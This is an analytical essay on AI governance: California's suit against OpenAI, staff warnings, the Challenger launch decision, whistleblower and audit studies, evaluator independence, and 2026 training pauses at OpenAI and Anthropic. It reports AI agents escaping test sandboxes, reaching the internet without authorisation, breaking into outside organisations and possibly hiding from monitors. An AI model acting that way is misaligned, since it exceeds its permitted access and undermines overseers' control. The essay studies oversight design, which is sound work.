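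International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that no court has ruled on these allegations. The state wants a judge to order changes at the company, strip it of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

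The allegation about culture would matter a great deal here if the state could prove it, but the state is ambiguous about the weeks before the attack, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped their test environment. If leaders ignored a warning, then warning them was not enough, but if the company missed the signs, leaders had no warning to ignore. OpenAI's own chronology mostly supports the second explanation, since the staff on call saw the agents' message board in June and advised that the test could continue. The attack is therefore weak evidence that executives overrule powerless people, and better evidence that those people can fail to recognise signs of a problem.

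The suit could produce better evidence. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. International Business Times UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. For each case, investigators could ask whether an employee had raised a concern beforehand and what happened to it. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it details of all the incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

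To show that the danger is urgent, the state quotes in its complaint a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to catastrophic loss of control. Although these employees had no power to change OpenAI's plans, the state is now citing their warning to ask a judge to change them.

### Did staff move Anthropic and OpenAI?

Public pressure seems to have led OpenAI to drop its restrictive exit agreements in May 2024, but the company gave up little by doing so. Cases in which staff got a company to delay or cancel something valuable are much harder to find.

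The largest attempt was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter released in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. It asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. More than 1,100 people had signed it at its launch, most of them employees of leading AI companies. Wang, who also signed, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff of frontier companies.

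Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and issued a public warning. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision and that his resignation caught lawmakers' attention. On September 12, Amodei promised outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman matched the promise the same day.

The letter and the resignation may have pushed the two chief executives into acting, but the attack in July could have caused all of it. The attack alarmed employees, lawmakers and executives at the same time, so Amodei might have written the same essay even if all his employees had kept quiet. He may also have started it before Coxon resigned. People also remember open letters better when a change of policy follows them.

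Besides the order of events, the one piece of evidence that staff influenced Amodei is his wording. His title echoes the name of the letter, and he used the word that Wang had coined, so staff almost certainly influenced how he described the problem. But the letter had asked for a slower pace, and his first concrete commitment was to let in evaluators. Anthropic did not promise a slowdown after METR's November assessment either. So far, staff have had more influence on how executives describe the problem than on how fast they proceed.

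Coxon's case also shows how hard it is to separate exit from voice. His warning got far more attention because he had given up his job to make it. But a company can replace one researcher, and a resignation that changes nothing may lead other worried people to stay and say nothing.

### The night before Challenger

The 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a much better-documented case, because a presidential commission led by William Rogers took evidence from nearly everyone involved in the decision. It is also unusually clear, because the people who understood the hazard warned their own managers and the customer before the launch and were overruled.

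Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber springs back into shape slowly, so in cold weather a ring might not seal the joint quickly enough after ignition. The coldest launch before *Challenger*, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak past a ring. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's engineers, warned his managers in writing that a failed seal could kill a crew.

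The forecast for the night of January 27, 1986, was well below freezing. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked their reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, but its engineers did not. Its managers left the call to confer, and Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then said it was time for a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch and did not ask the engineers to vote. After about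 half an hour, they rejoined the call and told NASA the evidence was inconclusive.

NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah signed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision to launch Challenger was flawed. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation against launching, at Marshall's urging and against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' objection. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

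That last finding matters for AI companies because it suggests that the engineers needed the power to escalate on the ladder of influence, but not necessarily a veto. Escalating would have meant getting their objection past the managers who had rejected it, in time for someone more senior to act. A written answer might also have helped if it had gone to the officials who made the final decision and recorded that the engineers still disagreed. McDonald's refusal to sign had no effect because someone else could sign in his place.

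The engineers also failed to present their best evidence. They discussed only the flights on which the rings were damaged, and these included a warm one, so temperature didn't seem to explain much. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody made that comparison on the night. Boisjoly later testified that NASA expected the engineers to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Few people can meet that standard in an evening with incomplete data, and a safety engineer who finds a gap two weeks before a release could easily be in the same position.

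In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard damage to the O-rings as normal because the shuttle had returned safely each time. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, better access to senior officials might have achieved less than the Commission believed, because those officials might have shared the same assumptions. AI developers could similarly come to regard it as normal for an agent to break out of a test if it does so several times without causing harm.

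*Challenger* is only one case, and it is famous because of how it ended. Managers presumably also overrule many engineers whose fears prove groundless, but nobody counts those cases. *Challenger* therefore shows that a clear warning from well-informed people can fail, but not how often this happens. The case is also relevant to how companies treat people who speak out after a disaster. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol moved both to lesser roles. Under pressure from the Commission and Congress, it later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

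### Fraud, hotlines and coal mines

Economists have studied larger numbers of cases in other industries. They did not randomly give some employees more power than others, so they all have to account for the possibility that companies with more outspoken staff differ in other ways.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identified who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported having been fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

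Money seems to have made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the federal government collect a share of the money recovered, and this applies to much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where such rewards were rare. The health care employees had no more say in their companies' decisions than other employees did, which counts against the claim that people will share what they know only in return for influence.

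At AI companies, too, insiders have the most revealing information. But employees can rarely collect a reward for exposing a dangerous model, and doing so could lower the value of the shares many of them own. Unlike fraud, a reckless training run may be legal. The study is also limited to frauds that became public, so it leaves out cases in which an employee complained internally and the company fixed the problem or kept it hidden.

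*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) studied those internal complaints using nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies made through hotlines run by one large provider. Companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 summary of an earlier version, Stubben and Welch reported that companies with clearly above-average hotline use (one standard deviation more) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

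This is the best evidence that warnings can work without power, because a person who calls a hotline has no control over what the company does next. The effect on lawsuits is modest, though. A company that would otherwise have faced 100 lawsuits would face about 93. Good management may explain part of that difference, since it could both encourage people to report problems and prevent lawsuits in other ways. Stubben and Welch controlled for many features of the companies, but nobody can control for every aspect of management.

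Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment, theft or conflicts of interest. A manager has little reason to protect a supervisor who is stealing, but an executive who learns that a monitoring tool has a gap may have to give up a very lucrative release. I therefore expect the result to apply well to small, cheap repairs inside AI companies and poorly to decisions about whether to release a major model. An AI company with very few internal reports should still worry about why.

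Coal mining provides evidence on whether safety improves when workers have more power than a hotline gives them. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?*, Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as mine size. Unionisation was associated with 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths. She focused on these because deaths and injuries such as amputations are hard to hide. However, union mines reported more minor injuries and more injuries overall.

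If a regulator had looked only at total injuries, the union mines would have seemed more dangerous. The more likely explanation is that union miners report more of their injuries, while fewer of them are seriously hurt.

The study can't separate the effects of protecting people who speak up from the effects of giving them power, because the union does both. It protects miners who complain, and its national contract lets safety committees have workers removed from areas of imminent danger. The results could come from either, or from some other difference between mines that unionised and mines that didn't. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit, so unionising doesn't guarantee it. The range for deaths is also very wide, because deaths are so rare that a few accidents could change the estimate.

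Another difference is that a miner who reports a weak roof is protecting himself and the people beside him from a danger he can see, while an AI safety researcher is mostly protecting strangers from something that may never happen. She therefore has less personal reason to speak up, and her managers can more easily believe that she is wrong.

### What records would settle the question

Nobody can do a study like Morantz's on AI companies yet, because catastrophes are too rare to count and the companies don't publish how they handle warnings. But researchers could learn a lot if companies extended the decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose into a register of every warning, the response to it, and whether the decision changed.

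A count of changed decisions would not be enough to show whether warnings work, because executives may act on the wrong ones. Suppose staff at a company give 60 formal warnings in a year, and executives change their plans after 15 of them. Independent experts then read all 60 without knowing what the executives did, and judge that 20 were well founded. If 14 of the 15 changes followed well-founded warnings, executives acted on 70% of the good warnings and 2.5% of the bad ones, and the company seems to listen well without giving anyone a veto. If only 5 of the changes followed well-founded warnings, executives acted on 25% of both the good and the bad warnings, which is no better than choosing at random.

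The same register could show whether more influence leads to more or better warnings. A company could require written answers to warnings in half its teams for six months and change nothing in the other half. One company would probably have too few warnings for a clear result, so several would need to pool their figures, perhaps through an outside evaluator that could keep the details confidential.

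One serious gap in a register is that it contains nothing about the people who decided not to speak. Evaluators who can interview staff in private could ask which concerns they kept to themselves, and why. After an incident, evaluators could also ask everyone who worked on the system whether they had doubts beforehand and whom they told. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would be a good place to start.

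## Can auditors be independent when the company chooses, admits or pays them?

An evaluator who interviews staff in private may learn things that would embarrass the company, but the interviews are of little use if she then softens what she publishes. An AI developer can influence her organisation in four ways. It may pay for the assessment. It usually chooses who carries it out. It controls access to its systems, so it can decline to invite a critic back. It may later become the organisation's customer, hire its staff, or buy it.

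Letting a company choose its evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators make different assumptions and put the chance that a model's safeguards fail at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If the company hires the most optimistic one, the public reads 2%, although the five average 6%. Paying that evaluator from a neutral fund wouldn't help, because the company would still have picked it. Picking an evaluator at random would remove this bias, but not the temptation to write a mild report in the hope of more work.

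The best evidence on how much such dependence matters comes from factories in western India.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. There were rules against cheating, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

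Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

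- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

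The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, most of them just under it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed, which is a reason to worry more about the terms an AI evaluator works under than about its character.

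About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded ten times the limit but rarely did so for small breaches. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

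The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules, so there was no comparison group for the bonus alone.

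### What AI companies could copy

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. The 34 to 42 audit firms in the Gujarat experiment did much the same work, whereas AI evaluation has a handful of organisations with different skills. A biosecurity group like SecureBio couldn't simply replace one that studies deception. If evaluators were barred from working at two companies at once, the six companies that signed the White House accord would need at least six qualified teams, and more for any real choice between them.

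Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as in finance. A frontier developer's training systems are probably harder to learn than a set of accounts. A realistic arrangement for AI might have an outside body assign one of two or three suitable teams for several years, during which the company could not dismiss it.

A central fund is easier because there are so few companies to collect from. If each of the six paid for a team of six people at $500,000 per person, plus $2 million of computing, each would contribute $5 million and the fund would total $30 million. For any company above the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois's audit law, $5 million is at most 1% of annual revenue. A company that supplies a sixth of the fund could threaten to leave it, so contributions would have to be fixed for several years.

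The repeat checks may be the most useful part, because they need only one extra team. That team could work out a random fifth of an evaluator's factual findings again from the raw records. In the invented case of the two-week release, an evaluator might report that the monitoring tool now covers second copies of the model. The checking team would plant its own forbidden actions and see whether the tool flagged them. Repeat checks work only for facts, because nobody can confirm an evaluator's judgement that a risk is "very low" by measuring again.

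An accuracy bonus has the same limitation. One way around it is to hide known faults in the material and pay evaluators according to how many they report. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar idea from economic theory, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

Even an exact copy of Gujarat's audit system might do less for AI than the system did for Gujarat's rivers. The plants there expected a regulator to punish them if accurate audits revealed violations, whereas most reports on AI companies go to readers who can't punish the companies.

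### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic points to bank examiners as a model for METR's role. A large American bank doesn't choose the Federal Reserve examiners who work inside it, pay their salaries or decide whether to let them in. If these examiners become deferential anyway, neutral funding and selection won't be enough to make AI evaluators independent.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks. His 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Managers pushed for consensus, which weakened the findings. One employee reported seeing examiners captured by the bank within three weeks of starting the job.

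Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and became one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts.

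The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her over her performance, not her view of Goldman. Goldman maintained that it had proper arrangements for handling conflicts of interest. A supervisor also has good reason to check one examiner's conclusion against her colleagues' views before imposing it on a bank. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, largely because the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation covered by the whistleblower statute, so the ruling didn't settle who was right about Goldman's policy.

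One exchange on the recordings is useful evidence regardless of why she was dismissed. Fed staff had just questioned Goldman about a deal that the Fed's senior supervisor at the bank considered legal but shady. A colleague suggested telling Goldman that the questions weren't necessarily criticism, because the Fed didn't want to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future. The officials had legal power to demand information, but they still worried that the bank would tell them less if they were too harsh.

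METR has no such power at Anthropic, so it has more reason to worry. But because it publishes its findings, other experts could at least criticise its reasoning if it was too lenient with the company.

METR's team is also much smaller than those that examine large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff. Rotation makes it harder for examiners to grow too friendly with a bank, but each replacement has to learn the bank from scratch. With six people, METR can't rotate many without losing much of what it knows. It could keep that knowledge and still help guard against friendliness by having colleagues who never visit the company review the draft,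 and by publishing any disagreement among the staff.

### Who pays and who might buy the evaluators

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. It depends on developers far more for access than for money. Of the 22 assessments on its list in late September 2026, 19 involved a company's cooperation, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. METR acknowledges that the need for good relations affected its four-company report.

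METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, so it could be judging whether a company has followed rules that METR helped design. This conflict is milder than one created by a commercial contract, but a second evaluator would be a better judge of whether the rules are good.

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer also depend on it for access. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, researchers warned in a 2024 open letter that testers were holding back because companies might ban their accounts or take legal action. The researchers asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing.

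Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two were already partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its Claude models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier.

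In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture appears to fail that test because it has a joint business group with Anthropic, and that partnership could be worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small nonprofit might have no work left if several developers shut it out, but the amount of business at stake matters more than whether the evaluator could survive losing it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one of which charges the companies it rates while the other charges investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose.

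A company may consider buying an evaluator as well as hiring it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, which relays a report by The Information. That was over four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February. There was no deal, reportedly because Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

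Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but its owners now know that a company they are helping to assess might make them several times richer, and a harsh public report could make another offer less likely. This conflict matters less here than it would in an audit, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed buying Trail of Bits, a security firm known for auditing cryptocurrency projects, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. If developers buy the best evaluation firms, their competitors will be reluctant to let those firms examine their systems, and the supply of outside evaluators will shrink.

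Undisclosed ties do the most damage because readers can't take them into account. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI wrote to test AI models. OpenAI had funded it and secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Epoch later said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now agrees that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest.

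People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop safety tests, and described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Experience at a developer can make an evaluator more sceptical and better informed. Moves in the other direction pose a greater risk, because an evaluator may hope for a much better-paid job at the company she is assessing.

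Cooling-off rules reduce that risk. American law generally makes a senior bank examiner wait a year after leaving her agency before she can work for a bank she examined. AI evaluators could put the same rule in their employment contracts and apply it only to the company a person has assessed, so that she could still join a competitor. It would still make recruitment harder, because evaluators already compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. A rule against holding shares in an assessed company would burden most people less, though former employees of that company might have to sell theirs.

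### Comparing the remedies

Auditors who refuse payment from developers avoid one conflict of interest but need another source of money. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. That limits the work to organisations with generous donors, who have opinions and interests too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs "a viable business model".

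| Remedy | What it mainly fixes | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment by the assessed company | About $30 million a year in the example above | The company may still choose the evaluator |
| Assignment by a public body | Selection | Little money, but slower starts and some poor matches | Evaluators still need cooperation, and politicians may interfere |
| Licensed auditors | Unqualified or conflicted firms | California's estimate for an early version of its register was $5–10 million a year | Companies can shop among licence holders |
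| A standing audit board | Weak or outdated standards, and lenient auditors if it can discipline them | Permanent expert staff | Industry may capture the board |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Confusion about how much an audit proves | More access and staff time at each higher level | The levels don't decide who chooses or pays the auditor |

Manheim and colleagues argue for a standing board. They say that fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly and that standards written by industry lack credibility. Their board would keep revising the standards and involve the public as well as companies and governments. It would examine a company's safety culture and how it develops its models, as well as the finished product.

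The United States created such a board for accounting in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, but it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies, so a board for AI should need far less. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the federal securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't adopt the idea.

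*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes grading audits from level 1, a time-limited look at particular systems, to level 4, continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labelling audits by level would stop a company from presenting a six-week pilot as a full audit. The labels would be most useful if each report also named who chose and paid the auditor, since even a deep audit can end in a lenient report. Labels also cannot remove the scientific limits of testing. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can inform release decisions, but other researchers interviewed for the article said that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

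The Gujarat study suggests that adopting only one of these remedies would be a mistake. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. Repeat checks alone would have been weak while plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them. Random assignment would have failed if the fee didn't cover the work.

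Pooled funding combined with repeat checks looks like the best place for AI companies to start. Neither needs a new law, and the six signatories of the White House accord could set both up by contract. An outside body should begin assigning evaluators as soon as there are enough teams to choose from. Until then, companies will keep choosing their own evaluators, and readers should treat a reassuring report with more caution than a critical one.

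### A trial with hidden faults

There are too few AI companies to repeat the Gujarat experiment by dividing them into two groups, but researchers could divide assessments instead. For each assessment, a neutral body would hide known faults, such as missing logs or wrongly labelled traffic, in a copy of the company's records. The company would choose and pay the evaluators for half of the assessments, and the neutral body would assign and pay them for the other half. Every team would give its notes to the neutral body before the company saw a draft.

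Suppose each half contains 40 hidden faults. If the teams the company chose recorded 30 in their notes but published only 18, while the assigned teams recorded 30 and published 28, dependence on the company would be the likely reason for the difference. If the chosen teams recorded only 18 and published them all, they were probably less skilled or less thorough, which would point to a problem with selection. The researchers would have to count the company's redactions separately, so that they didn't blame an evaluator for leaving out something it had tried to publish.

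The best comparison would use the same evaluators under both arrangements, as the Gujarat study did with some of its auditors. Evaluators who knew that faults had been hidden would probably take more care than usual, so the trial might understate the problem. We would also learn little about how they judge risks that nobody planted. But the trial would need only a few evaluators and a few willing companies, and we could count what each team found and was prepared to publish instead of arguing about motives.

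## Are powers to stop a release or a training run used, and used well?

A company can still release a model after an evaluator has found and published every fault in it. Someone with stop authority, the top rung of the ladder of influence, could prevent that. But that person might never use the power, might use it and be overruled within days, or might block safe releases and let dangerous ones through.

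The number of times a company has stopped a release or a training run doesn't show how well the power to stop one works. If a head of safety has never blocked a release, she may be timid, or managers may fix problems early because they know she would otherwise block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore care more about how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They call a stop authority that has been neither used nor tested "a claim, not a fact", and want companies to test it with independent observers present.

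### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit company that built its models. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

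The four OpenAI directors used their power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, not to halt a release or a training run. WilmerHale, a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI, concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. But Helen Toner, one of the four, has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors can't judge whether a release is safe if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

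By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and the crisis threatened a planned share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, in which employees expected to sell some of their shares. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would come back. Only one of the four directors stayed on the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

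The board had formal authority, and WilmerHale found that it had acted within its discretion, but it lacked real authority. Altman's supporters prevailed because they could leave, which Hirschman called exit, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model real authority goes to whoever is better informed. OpenAI had about 770 employees, and if everyone who signed had left, the directors would have controlled a company of about 40 people.

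The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff and investors almost no warning and little explanation, and WilmerHale criticised them for acting without holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Halting one release would have threatened fewer people's jobs and shares than dismissing a popular chief executive. Staff and investors might therefore not overturn every stop, but the episode does show that a legal right to decide can have little effect if the people who do the work refuse to accept the decision.

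The crisis also supports the earlier point that staff influence does not necessarily favour caution. Transformer reported that several employees known for their concern about safety appeared not to have signed the letter. One of them, Jan Leike, had nevertheless called on the board to resign. By May 2024 eight such people had left OpenAI. Leike, who led research on controlling future systems, said on leaving that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

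### The stops of 2026

In 2026 the pressure to stop came from inside the companies. In February, though, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published six months later. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

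Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer, although no outsider had the power to make them.

| What stopped in 2026 | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, from late July | The Hugging Face attack | Training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run started again on August 28 |
| Some of OpenAI's work on Astra, from August 7 | Internal tests of its hacking ability | OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 |
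| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Claude's break-ins at outside organisations | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, in September | An agent's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI resumed on October 1 |
| OpenAI's October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

OpenAI has not named the people who made these decisions. Altman announced the July pause on August 18. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Under the company's 2025 framework, he or someone he names makes the final decision on releases.

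The July pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even so, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

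The slowdown of Astra is better evidence that a company can act before its model does any harm, because Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* reports that the decision was based on internal evaluations. But OpenAI made it less than three weeks after discovering its own part in the attack, so executives had an unusually strong reason to take the results seriously.

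Anthropic at first took a different public position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a company can pause some of a model's training environments and keep training it in others. The evidence behind this pause also came from the company itself, whose searches of old transcripts had uncovered the break-ins.

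### Two and a half hours in September

On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline sent questions to an outside chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its new safeguards in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that teams should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within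 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

No executive seems to have overruled anyone that day. The staff apparently had an alert and a rule requiring them to pause, and still hesitated. A company that wants people to use their authority to stop therefore has to make it obvious when they should, and probably has to have them practice.

OpenAI's later decisions were firmer. Its safety case for the run, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. When that proved false, OpenAI stopped the run for good and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The safety case made the decision to stop easier to defend, because OpenAI had already written down what had to be true for the run to be safe.

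OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It set itself two conditions, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its defences further. During those tests, its agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet through flaws that the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

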